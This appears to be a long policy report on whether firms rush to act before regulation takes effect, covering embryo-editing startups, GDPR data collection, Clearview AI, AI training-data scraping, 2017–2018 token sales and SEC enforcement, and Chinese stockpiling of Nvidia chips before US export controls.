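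The companies have not moved as fast as the boldest predictions. Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics had closed by March 2026. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Tie then launched Origin Genomics, which said it would work only in the United States and follow federal and state rules. In June 2026, *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) quoted her as saying the company would focus only on diseases and that the technology was not ready for enhancement. That September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was still testing its method.

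A binding moratorium with a known start date might still tempt a company to hurry. An early birth could serve as publicity. A scientist quoted by Scientific American said that some people already treat He Jiankui's experiment as evidence of safety because nobody has reported health problems in the twins. But a company would have to edit new embryos for every customer, so unless lawmakers exempted clinics already operating, a ban would end its business and it would have to recover its costs before then.

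### Why most scientists waited

Researchers mostly observed the pauses on research. Cook-Deegan found only two known violations of the recombinant DNA guidelines. One, the UCSF breach, seems to have begun by mistake. The other was deliberate and is the closest of these cases to front-running. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had spent 14 months trying to get his university's ethics board to approve a gene therapy experiment. In July 1980, probably expecting a refusal, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. The board rejected his plan the day after he finished.

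Cline already needed permission, so he was breaking existing rules as well as trying to act before a decision. He lost his position as department chair and several grants. For three years he also had to attach the report on his misconduct to certain applications, including any for NIH money. Most scientists in his field would have feared these penalties more than a fine, because they could not run a laboratory without grants. Under the decision rule described earlier, they faced high expected penalties and had no prospect of an exemption.

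An accusation alone could hold up a scientist's grants. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for the recombinant DNA work of Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who openly considered the dangers imaginary. His grants for that work were on hold for five months before investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules.

Journals mattered because scientists usually have to publish to get credit for a discovery, and publishing gives rivals and investigators something to check. In the UCSF patent case, experts analysed the data in the team's 1977 *Science* paper for signs of what had happened. A scientist who broke the rules to get a result first therefore risked exposing the breach by publishing the result. This safeguard was imperfect. The UCSF breach took months to come out, even though many people in the laboratory knew about it,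 and other violations may never have come to light.

The prospect of a stricter law also encouraged scientists to follow the NIH guidelines, because they understood that a scandal could turn Congress against the whole field. The NIH helped by relaxing the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. Cook-Deegan believes that scientists would have broken more burdensome or less flexible guidelines more often.

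This kind of control weakens when the money comes from elsewhere. From 1980, US governments refused to fund most research on in vitro fertilisation, and the work moved to private clinics funded by patients' fees. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way to influence the field. The stem cell clinics also earn their money from patients, whom they can attract without grants or scientific papers.

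Embryo-editing companies also rely on private money, but they still depend on regulators and the owners of editing tools. They can reach US patients most easily with FDA approval, and universities and research institutes own many of the best tools. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer methods, told Undark that its written licences forbid licensees from making inherited changes in humans. A company that ignored this could face a patent lawsuit even in a country where embryo editing is legal, if the institute held a patent there.

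## Personal data collected before privacy laws

There is little sign that companies rushed to collect personal data before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. EU lawmakers adopted it in April 2016 and it applied from 25 May 2018, so companies knew its terms and start date two years ahead. That makes it a good test of the common claim that companies hurried to collect data because privacy laws were on the way. Most companies seem to have carried on as before during those two years, and many websites cut back only when the deadline arrived.

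### Why collecting early earned no exemption

The GDPR covers collecting, using and storing information about identifiable people, including email addresses and the codes websites use to recognise a visitor. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to handle this data.

The GDPR applies to old data as well as new. According to GDPR.eu's *Recital 171 Repeal of Directive 95/46/EC and transitional provisions*, companies had two years to bring their existing handling of personal data into line. They could keep relying on consent from before the GDPR only if the way they had obtained it met the new conditions.

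From May 2018, the GDPR applied to personal data that companies had already collected, just as it did to new data. An email address collected in 2017 was covered, for example, whereas an e-cigarette that reached US shops by August 2016 could stay on sale for years without approval. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the chance of an exemption for existing data was close to zero, so the coming law added almost nothing to the value of collecting data early.

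Keeping a large store of data also became more expensive. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the GDPR raised the average firm's cost of data by 22 per cent, because firms had to secure data better, keep records of its use and answer requests to correct or delete it.

The GDPR also raised the maximum fines. They had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022). Under the GDPR the maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €40 million.

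Companies still had some reasons to collect data early. Regulators cannot easily see what companies store, so a company might have expected to keep old data unnoticed. It could also have used the data before the deadline to learn which customers respond to which adverts, and kept that knowledge afterwards. Collecting the same data later would be harder because some people would refuse. *Regulating Privacy Online*, a study of 1,084 online firms, estimates that opt-outs reduced the data these firms recorded by 4 to 15 per cent.

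### Did firms store more data before the deadline?

Demirer and colleagues provide the most direct test of the claim. They used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare about 16,300 firms in the EU with 16,400 in the United States from July 2015 to March 2020, allowing for differences in industry and earlier cloud use.

Before May 2018, EU firms' data storage grew almost in line with that of the US firms. It should have grown faster if the EU firms had been hoarding data, and Demirer and colleagues report "limited evidence for anticipation effects". After the deadline, EU firms stored 12.9 per cent less than expected from the comparison with US firms in the first year and 25.7 per cent less in the second. They did not necessarily delete anything, since their storage may only have grown more slowly.

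The study measures total gigabytes stored rather than the amount of personal data, and a company could collect millions of email addresses without noticeably changing that total. It also leaves out firms that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, which probably excludes the largest advertising and social media companies. The European Commission had proposed the GDPR in January 2012, but the study's data would not show any rush to collect data before mid-2015.

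By the end of the study, the US firms were also expecting a privacy law. California passed one in June 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. If US firms collected more data ahead of it, EU firms would appear to have cut back more than they did. This could affect the estimates for the period after May 2018, but not the finding that EU firms did not rush to collect data before then.

### Consent emails and Facebook's new terms

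Few firms complied early either. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which only 10 per cent of firms expected to comply before May 2018.

The most visible preparation came in the last few weeks, when companies sent many emails asking people for permission to stay in touch. Many companies had first obtained consent through methods such as pre-ticked boxes, which did not meet the new standard. Asking again was risky, because a company could lose the right to contact anyone who ignored the message. The emails probably made many mailing lists shorter.

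Until the spring of 2018, every Facebook user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary, which is subject to EU rules. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reports that this arrangement would have given almost 1.9 billion people GDPR protection. That spring, Facebook moved its members in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to new terms outside the Irish company. About 370 million users in Europe were still covered, according to figures in SBS's *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law*.

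Facebook said it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, whichever company a user had a contract with. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said it would apply the EU law globally "in spirit". The timing and effect of the change strongly suggest that Facebook wanted to limit its legal exposure, but the company did not give that as its reason. The change was avoidance rather than front-running, because it did not involve collecting data sooner.

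### Web tracking and apps

Most websites load code from other companies to show adverts, play videos or count visitors, and this code can also record what visitors do. Researchers can date changes in this web tracking more precisely because anyone with the right software can see which companies a page contacts when it loads.

Peukert and colleagues checked 110,706 websites about every two weeks from May 2017 to November 2018. The number of outside domains that each site contacted rose until the deadline. The median number of outside services per site had already grown fourfold in 20 years, or about 7 per cent a year. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, put the increase in the year before the deadline at 6 per cent, based on the work of Peukert and colleagues. The two figures measure slightly different things, but comparing them gives no evidence that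 growth sped up.

Johnson and colleagues loaded about 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, starting two days before the deadline. The average number of outside companies per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4 within about a week, and three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. Because they had only one round of data from before the deadline, they checked 1,322 of the sites in another dataset. Tracking on those sites barely changed between March and April 2018, so most had neither increased tracking nor started to cut back.

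Sites reduced their outside connections even where the law did not apply. The table shows the immediate changes that Peukert and colleagues estimated.

| Website's location and audience | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU, with an EU audience | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU, with an audience elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU, with an EU audience | −4.5% | −7.0% |
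| Outside the EU, with an audience elsewhere (not covered by the GDPR) | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Cookies are small files that let a site or tracker recognise a returning browser, so the number of domains setting them is a better measure of personal data collection than the total number of connections. The total soon resumed its earlier growth, but the number of domains setting cookies did not.

Johnson and colleagues found that the average number of outside companies per site had returned to its old level by the end of 2018, although the number of advertising companies was still 6 per cent lower. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Website operators who had expected strict enforcement may have become less cautious when it did not come.

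In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) followed 294 publishers until December 2019. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 to 22.8 at publishers covered by the GDPR, and from 9.3 to 19.4 at the others. If the first group had added as many trackers as the second, its average would have reached 26.7, so the researchers conclude that the law reduced tracking by about 15 per cent.

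That estimate assumes that, without the law, both groups would have added the same number of trackers. If their tracker counts had instead grown by the same percentage, the publishers covered by the GDPR would have reached almost 35 trackers, and the reduction would be about a third. A rush before the deadline would also have distorted the comparison, but the other studies make a large rush unlikely.

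Some apparent changes come from how researchers collected the data. *Clash of the Trackers* (2019) counted 1,036 outside domains in January 2018 and 1,096 in May, but the May count covered about 80,000 sites instead of 30,000. Results also vary by type of site. eSecurity Planet's *One Year into GDPR* cites an Oxford University study in which cookies set without consent on news sites fell by 22 per cent, but *Clash of the Trackers* describes a study of 1,200 popular EU sites that found no significant general change.

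Apps show a clearer decline. Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps halved after it took effect. The cost of complying is a more likely explanation than an earlier rush to launch, as happened with Swedish cars, because the GDPR also applied to apps already in the store and many of those disappeared.

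### Clearview AI's face database

Clearview AI, a US company founded in 2017, copied photographs of faces from Facebook and other websites without asking the people in them. It sells police a tool that searches these photographs for a match. Clearview had collected more than three billion images by January 2020, when The New York Times revealed what it was doing. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said the company had more than 30 billion.

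Clearview reached this scale before lawmakers wrote rules aimed specifically at such databases. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted copying from the internet. Clearview is not known to have hurried because it expected this or any other ban, so an intent to act before a rule arrived can only be inferred. Existing laws already covered some of its collection. Since 2008, nine years before Clearview began, Illinois had required companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces.

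European regulators penalized Clearview after it had built its database. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Regulators also ordered it to delete data about residents of their countries. These decisions are hard to enforce because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it.

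In 2022 Clearview settled a case the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under the Illinois law. It agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop offering it to Illinois police for five years. In 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value, or about $52 million at an earlier valuation.

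Clearview kept its database and could still sell searches to police in other states. Collecting the data first therefore left it with a valuable asset, but it lost much of its potential market and almost a quarter of its value.

### Text and images for training AI

AI companies train their models on text and images from public websites, some of which contain personal data. Collecting this data early can benefit them in a way that it could not under the GDPR. A website owner can refuse permission through robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid, but this affects only later visits. A company that has already copied the site keeps its copy, so a company that expects more restrictions has a reason to copy sites now.

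Much of the copying happened before website owners had a simple way to refuse a particular AI company. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which it had trained largely on web pages. It published instructions for blocking its own crawler in August 2023.

Many website owners then added restrictions. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers, examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, owners used robots.txt to disallow crawling of at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, one of the most widely used datasets, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted the copying of 45 per cent of all the text in C4.

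These figures show how owners responded to AI companies. They don't show that AI companies collected data faster because they expected restrictions. Requests from OpenAI's training crawler did roughly quadruple between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. But AI companies wanted more data anyway as their models and budgets grew, and nobody has estimated how much they would have collected if they had expected no new limits.

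Court records give some evidence of motive. In June 2025, US judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling quoted Anthropic's chief executive on avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully. The quote shows that the company wanted to save time and effort under existing copyright law, but not that it was trying to act before a new rule.

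Companies have since paid to license some of this material. The Associated Press agreed to license part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and Reddit made a deal with Google in 2024. A company that had copied similar material earlier might have avoided paying for it, but only if courts found the copying legal.

Social media companies have less need to hurry because they already hold years of their users' posts, but they need permission to use them. Google changed its privacy policy in July 2023 to say it could train AI models on publicly available information. Meta told European users in 2024 that it would train on their public posts, paused at the Irish regulator's request, and went ahead in May 2025 with a form for people who objected. In November 2025, LinkedIn began using the data of European members who had not opted out. Each company could use posts that people had written long before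 it announced the change.

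## Token sales before securities enforcement

In 2017 and 2018, companies around the world raised almost $27 billion by selling digital tokens, according to PwC's *4th ICO / STO Report* (2019). US securities law already covered many of the sales to Americans, so the companies making those sales could expect the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to start enforcing existing law against them. They were not trying to get ahead of a new law.

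### How a token sale works

In a token sale, or initial coin offering (ICO), a company creates digital tokens and sells them to investors, usually for the cryptocurrencies bitcoin or ether. *Initial coin offerings (ICOs)* (Masiak, Block and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. The company publishes a white paper, which resembles a business plan but does not have to meet any standard. It may sell some tokens privately at a discount before opening the sale to everyone. Exchanges then list the token, often months later, so that buyers can resell it. Some tokens give the holder a share in a business, while holders can use others to pay for a service that the company has yet to build.

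A company that sells securities, such as shares, to the US public must register the sale with the SEC and give buyers detailed information, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Courts use the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, to decide whether a less familiar product is a security. In that case, a Florida company had sold strips of an orange grove to people who mostly left a related company to grow and sell the fruit. The Court treated the arrangement as a security because the buyers had invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's work.

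A token would probably be a security if people buy it because they expect its developers to build a popular network and push up the price, even if they will also be able to spend it on that network. It probably would not be if people buy it only to play a finished game.

On 25 July 2017 the SEC published a report concluding that tokens sold in 2016 by the DAO, an online investment fund, were securities. One reason, singled out by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2017), was that holders could profit from the efforts of others. The SEC did not penalise anyone over the DAO, but it warned other sellers that securities law could apply to them, whatever they called their tokens, depending on the facts of each sale (SEC, 2017).

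A company that sold unregistered securities in June 2017 broke the law just as much as one that sold them in August, because the DAO report did not create a cut-off date. Hurrying could help only if the SEC was less likely to pursue a finished sale, or if a company could raise the money before warnings frightened investors away. Under the earlier decision rule, the chance of an exemption was zero, so the decision depended on the expected penalty.

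### Did sales speed up before officials acted?

There is no official record of how much token sales raised, and private estimates differ widely. In *Four Years of Token Sales, Visualized in One Graphic*, Galka (2017) used payments recorded on the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks to estimate that token sales had raised about $6.4 billion by the end of November 2017. Other estimates, based on what companies reported, ranged from $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion.

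The table therefore shows only the broad pattern. Most of its figures come from the news site CoinDesk, through its own *$257 Million* (2017), Wang (2017) and Finance Magnates (2018). The October and November 2017 figures are Galka's, and the last figure is from the research firm Autonomous Research, as reported in Bloomberg's *ICO funding drops to lowest in 16 months*.

| Period | Amount raised | Official action |
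|---|---|---|
| April–June 2017 | $797m in total | |
| July 2017 | More than $500m | SEC's DAO report (25 July) |
| August 2017 | $134m | |
| 1–17 September 2017 | $517m | China's ban (4 September) |
| October 2017 | $1.39bn | |
| November 2017 | $1.38bn | |
| December 2017 | $1.44bn | SEC stops a sale by the app maker Munchee |
| January 2018 | $1.79bn | |
| February 2018 | $2.38bn | |
| March 2018 | $2.15bn | |
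| August 2018 | $326m | |

Token sales were already growing quickly before the DAO report, and July was the largest month so far. But the SEC had not announced a date for the report, so companies had no known deadline to sell before. The Tezos and EOS sales also made up nearly half of July's total in Galka's data.

The August fall looks like a response to the report, though some of it probably occurred because August had no sales as large as July's two biggest. Crowdfund Insider's *January Best Month Ever for ICOs as $1.51 Billion Raised* (2018) notes that it was the only monthly fall of 2017 in another tracker's figures. Sales recovered in September. Even excluding the $257 million that Filecoin raised in a sale that ended early that month, the first 17 days brought in almost twice as much as all of August.

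Filecoin limited its sale to wealthy investors to qualify for an exemption from registration. Other companies may have done something similar, since private sales and presales accounted for 60 per cent of the money recorded by the tracker that Crowdfund Insider cites. Some of the growth after the DAO report may therefore have come from companies adapting to the law.

China gave companies even less chance to act early. The law firm Skadden (2017) cites a Chinese industry association's count of 65 sales in the first half of 2017, which raised about $400 million. According to the National Law Review, the September ban stopped new sales and required companies to return money they had already raised. A Chinese company that had rushed to sell tokens that summer would therefore have gained little. Fortune's *Cryptocurrency Chaos as China Cracks Down on Initial Coin Offerings* (2017) describes start-ups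 halting or reversing their plans.

Enforcement in the United States began slowly. On 25 September 2017 the SEC set up a Cyber Unit whose work included token sales (Dechert, 2017), and four days later it brought its first fraud case over a token sale. In December it stopped Munchee's sale for failure to register, without alleging fraud. Companies raised more money in each of the next two months. The SEC first fined a company solely for failing to register a token sale in November 2018, three months after monthly sales had fallen to about a tenth of their level at the start of the year.

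Cryptocurrency prices explain the boom better than any of these events. Masiak and colleagues studied weekly sales from January 2017 to December 2018 and found that sales grew after bitcoin and ether rose in price. Part of the growth in dollar terms occurred because investors mostly paid in those currencies, so the same amount of ether was worth more dollars when its price was high. But the number of completed sales also grew after prices rose.

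Their model did not include regulation, so it cannot rule out that a smaller rush to sell before regulation added to the boom. In *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker looked for such a rush in other countries after China and South Korea banned token sales in September 2017. They reasoned that companies elsewhere would expect their own governments to ban them too. Using quarterly data from up to 108 countries, and adjusting for the bitcoin price, news coverage and other factors, they estimated that the bans raised the number of sales elsewhere by 83 per cent in the next quarter. The number then fell by 21 per cent a quarter.

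The number of sales with low ratings from reviewers rose even more, by 133 per cent, while there was only weak evidence that the number of highly rated ones increased. This fits a rush, since a company can write a vague white paper quickly but needs longer to develop a serious product. The total amount raised did not increase immediately after the bans, so the extra sellers were competing for the same money.

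The study's main weakness is that it has no unaffected group for comparison. It treats the bans as affecting every country in the same quarter, which was also the quarter of the SEC's DAO report. Bitcoin's price then rose above $19,000 in December 2017, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such an extreme boom. Some of the extra sales may also have come from Chinese and South Korean teams that moved abroad. The result is suggestive evidence of front-running among weaker projects, but the 83 per cent figure is probably too uncertain to use to estimate the size of the effect.

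Other companies may have responded by moving. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) estimates that Europe gained about 14 sales a month relative to other regions after the DAO report, with no such divergence beforehand. That figure overstates the shift, because Europe already had more sales than most regions and so gained more from a worldwide boom. In the paper's data, Europe's share of sales rose from 43 to 50 per cent. If it had stayed at 43 per cent, Europe would have had about 140 fewer sales over four and a half years, or two to three a month. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the DAO report caused the change.

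### What three issuers kept

Block.one, Kik and Telegram sold unregistered tokens before the SEC acted, and each later settled with the SEC or lost to it in court. Whether the sales were profitable depended on how much of the money the company could keep.

| Company | Amount raised | Penalty | Penalty as share of amount raised | Money it had to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block.one | $4.1bn | $24m | 0.6% | None |
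| Kik | About $98m | $5m | 5% | None |
| Telegram | $1.7bn | $18.5m | 1% | More than $1.2bn |

Block.one, which developed the EOS software, sold 900 million tokens between June 2017 and June 2018. The SEC (2019) noted that the sale began shortly before the DAO report and continued for nearly a year after it. Galka counted only $200 million for EOS in July 2017, so Block.one probably raised most of the money after the SEC's position was public and gained more from continuing the sale than from starting it early.

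If Block.one had held the $4.1 billion in cash at 5 per cent interest, it would have earned enough to cover the $24 million penalty in about six weeks. It also agreed to pay $27.5 million to investors who had sued it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2021). If paid in full, that would have brought the total to $51.5 million, or 1.3 per cent of what the company had raised. A company certain of the same treatment would have had little financial reason to hold back from a token sale.

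Comparing the penalty with the whole $4.1 billion may make the SEC look more lenient than it was. Block.one sold tokens worldwide, but the SEC could act only on sales connected to the United States. If US investors had supplied a tenth of the money, the penalty would have been about 6 per cent of their share. Kik raised more than $55 million from US investors, according to the SEC, so its penalty was about 9 per cent of that amount.

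Kik, a Canadian company with a messaging app, held its public token sale in September 2017, less than two months after the DAO report. It fought the SEC's lawsuit instead of settling at once. In September 2019 it announced that it would close the app and cut its staff to 19 to continue the case and concentrate on its token. A judge ruled against Kik in September 2020, by which time the dispute had cost it far more than the eventual $5 million penalty. The SEC alleged that Kik's managers had expected to run out of money during 2017, which would have given them a reason to sell tokens quickly whatever regulators were planning.

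Telegram, another messaging company, raised money in early 2018 from wealthy investors under contracts that promised them tokens later. It argued that the sale was private and therefore exempt from registration. The SEC sued in October 2019, shortly before the tokens were due. In March 2020 a judge stopped Telegram from delivering them because he expected the investors to resell them to the public. He treated the private contracts and the expected resales as parts of one public offering.

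Telegram lost the most, largely because the SEC acted before the company had delivered any tokens. Its investors held only contracts, which provided for refunds if the network did not launch on time, so a refund was a straightforward remedy. Block.one's and Kik's buyers already had tokens they could trade, and many had probably sold them.

But delivering the tokens did not guarantee that a company could keep the money. In November 2018 the SEC fined two companies, Airfox and Paragon, $250,000 each and required them to offer refunds, although both had delivered their tokens. Block.one, whose sale was more than 200 times as large as either of theirs, settled on better terms.

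None of the three companies in the table is known to have hurried its sale because it expected the SEC to act, but their cases show how much the expected penalty in the decision rule can vary. Block.one's penalty was less than 1 per cent of the money it raised, and Telegram's was more than 70 per cent if refunds are included.

### The European Union's transition period

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in May 2023, offers a cleaner test of front-running because it had a published cut-off date. From 30 December 2024, exchanges and other companies providing crypto-asset services needed authorisation. Companies operating legally under national law before that date could continue until a regulator granted or refused them authorisation, or until 1 July 2026 at the latest.

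A company that opened in mid-December 2024 could therefore start earning money at once, while one that opened in January had to obtain authorisation first. But unlike authorisation, the exemption did not let a company serve the whole EU. It also ended within 18 months, so a company that wanted to stay in business still had to meet the full requirements.

National governments could shorten the transition period. France allowed the full 18 months, but Germany allowed 12 and the Netherlands six. If companies were hurrying to qualify, registrations in late 2024 should have risen further above their usual level in France than in the Netherlands.

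Bitcoin passed $100,000 for the first time in December 2024, just before the cut-off date. The boom alone could raise the count in one country, so it matters to compare two countries that were both affected. A researcher would have to measure each rise as a percentage of the country's usual level, because one country may have a larger industry.

The total number of companies on a national register would be a poor guide to whether there was a rush to register. Estonia was a popular place to register until it tightened its law in 2022. By May 2023, nearly 400 companies had given up or lost their authorisations and only 100 were left. Because of that drop, a comparison of 2021 and 2024 totals could hide a later rush. Some registered companies were also inactive, and MiCA's exemption required a company to have provided services before the cut-off date.

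Monthly counts of new registrations, along with the date each company first served customers, would show whether companies rushed to enter the market. A fall in the number of companies after July 2026 would not establish this, because a company could leave for reasons unrelated to when it entered.

### The US reversal after 2024

Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the SEC set up a task force to write clearer rules for crypto-assets. On 27 February it dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, without a fine. It had sued Coinbase in 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange. Over the next three months it also dropped its cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance.

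In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Under the law, issuers must back their stablecoins fully with reserves, and stablecoins from approved issuers are not securities. The law did not legalise fundraising like Block.one's and Kik's, because people do not buy a stablecoin hoping its price will rise.

A broader bill on market structure, the CLARITY Act, would divide responsibility for other tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates markets in goods such as oil and wheat. The House of Representatives passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. The Senate worked on its own legislation, and its agriculture committee approved a version on a party-line vote in January 2026.

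One explanation for the reversal is that the industry had become too large to suppress. By 2024 millions of Americans owned cryptocurrency, and the political group Fairshake spent more than $130 million on that year's congressional elections. Its largest donors were Coinbase, the token issuer Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On this view, the companies had succeeded at regulatory entrepreneurship: they built a business under unfavorable law and used the proceeds to change it.

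The election was clearly the immediate cause of the SEC's change of course, which came about five weeks after a new president took office and replaced the agency's leadership. Size alone cannot explain the timing, because the industry was already large in 2023, when the SEC sued Coinbase and Binance within two days of each other. The industry's growth mattered mainly because it paid for political spending and gave politicians customers to appeal to. It is hard to know how many votes this changed, since crypto was a minor issue for most voters.

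Court rulings had weakened the SEC's position before the election. In July 2023 a judge ruled that Ripple had not sold securities when it sold tokens to anonymous buyers on exchanges, although its direct sales to institutions did break the law. The next month an appeals court found that the SEC had unfairly rejected a fund that would hold bitcoin. But another judge declined to follow the Ripple reasoning, and in March 2024 the judge in the Coinbase case allowed most of the SEC's claims to proceed, so the courts had not forced the agency to drop that case.

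The reversal also helped some companies much more than others. Coinbase paid nothing, while Ripple still had to pay a $125 million penalty for its sales to institutions. For companies that sold tokens in 2017, the reversal came more than seven years after the DAO report. Few start-ups could have planned to wait that long, and Kik gave up its messaging app within about two years of its token sale.

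## AI chips and AI models ahead of export controls and AI laws

The clearest front-running in AI has involved chips. In early 2025, Chinese companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors before the United States restricted them. Developers have shown little sign of rushing to release AI models ahead of new laws. They have sometimes held models back from Europe, and several launched new ones just after an EU cut-off date, although launching a few days earlier would have earned them an exemption.

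### Orders for Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for China and made it weak enough to comply with earlier US export controls. By early 2025 a ban on the H20 looked possible. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s from January to March. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China.

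These orders were far above the usual level. *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) reports that analysts had estimated Nvidia's H20 shipments to China at $12 billion in 2024, or about $3 billion a quarter. Comparing the orders with that average exaggerates the jump, because a company can order in one quarter what it wants delivered over a year. The H20 was also new in 2024, so quarterly sales had probably risen above the average by the end of the year.

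Fewer chips arrived than companies had ordered. The table sets the reported orders beside the H20 figures that NVIDIA (2025) gave investors.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Reported orders, January–March 2025 | At least $16bn |
| Sold from 27 January until the licence requirement | $4.6bn |
| Not shipped by 27 April because of the requirement | $2.5bn |
| Sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter | About $8bn |

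Nvidia's three figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the orders reported by The Information. The Information relied on two anonymous sources, so this rough match makes its number more believable. The match also suggests that Chinese companies had ordered about six months of supply. It could be partly luck, since Nvidia's figures leave out most of January and may include orders the company expected but had not yet received.

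Nvidia delivered less than a third of these orders before the licence requirement, even if every H20 it sold after 26 January went to fill them. It sold about $64 million of H20s a day in that period, compared with an average of $33 million a day in 2024. But Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue had grown 73 per cent in a year, and if H20 sales had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $57 million a day without any rush. The front-running therefore shows up mainly in orders rather than sales.

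Buyers also ordered the H20 because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a popular model in January 2025, and the chip is well suited to running such models. They would probably have placed some of the $16 billion in orders without any threat of a ban. The evidence of their intent also comes from a news report, not from their own documents.

Nvidia does not seem to have gained much from its customers' foresight. It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use. An investor quoted in Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) thought the company had been "a little blindsided". AR-15 makers had a similar surplus in 1994.

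The buyers who received their chips did better, at least for a while, because they had H20s when nobody could import more. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government would grant licences after all, but the Chinese government soon began discouraging companies from buying the chip.

### High-bandwidth memory in 2024

Chinese companies had reportedly done something similar a year earlier with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it in quantity. Asia Financial's *China’s Huawei, Baidu Stockpile Samsung Chips to Beat US Curbs* (2024), based on a Reuters report, describes Huawei, Baidu and many start-ups buying more of Samsung's memory from early 2024 because they expected US restrictions. Sales to China made up about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024.

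The US government was expected to publish the restrictions in August 2024 but did not do so until December, which gave the buyers several more months.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the H20. Without China's share for earlier years, the 30 per cent figure does not show whether that share rose. Chinese companies also had other reasons to turn to Samsung. Micron had stopped selling them this memory the year before, SK Hynix had sold out its production for 2024, and an investment director told Reuters that American AI companies had booked the other manufacturers' capacity.

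Stockpiled memory may still matter more than one would expect from its price. Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E memory in its own AI processor, the Ascend, while Chinese manufacturers were still trying to produce the previous generation. Huawei could therefore use each stored stack in a Chinese chip later, when it could no longer import the memory.

### Why chips suit stockpiling

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border. A chip that is already in China needs no licence, and the US government has no practical way to take it back. In the earlier decision rule, the chance of an exemption is therefore close to 100 per cent for chips that arrive before the controls take effect.

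Chips are also small, durable and valuable, and a buyer can install them at once or store them. The main costs of buying early are interest and the value the chips lose as they age. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips six months before it needs them, borrows the money at 5 per cent a year, and expects the chips to lose 30 per cent of their value each year. Buying early costs about $25 million in interest and $150 million in lost value. If going without the chips would cost the company $500 million, buying early is worthwhile when the chance of a ban is above 35 per cent. A company that can use the chips immediately loses much less, so buying early is worthwhile even if a ban is less likely.

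Buyers also have a reason to act before any official announcement, since the government can impose export controls without notice, as it did with some in October 2023. Advanced chips take months to make, so a customer who places a large order a few weeks before a ban may get nothing.

Renting chips in another country is less secure because their owner has to follow later US rules, such as the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

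### Models withheld from Europe

AI developers have sometimes been slow to release models where they feared regulation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI policy research group GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States.

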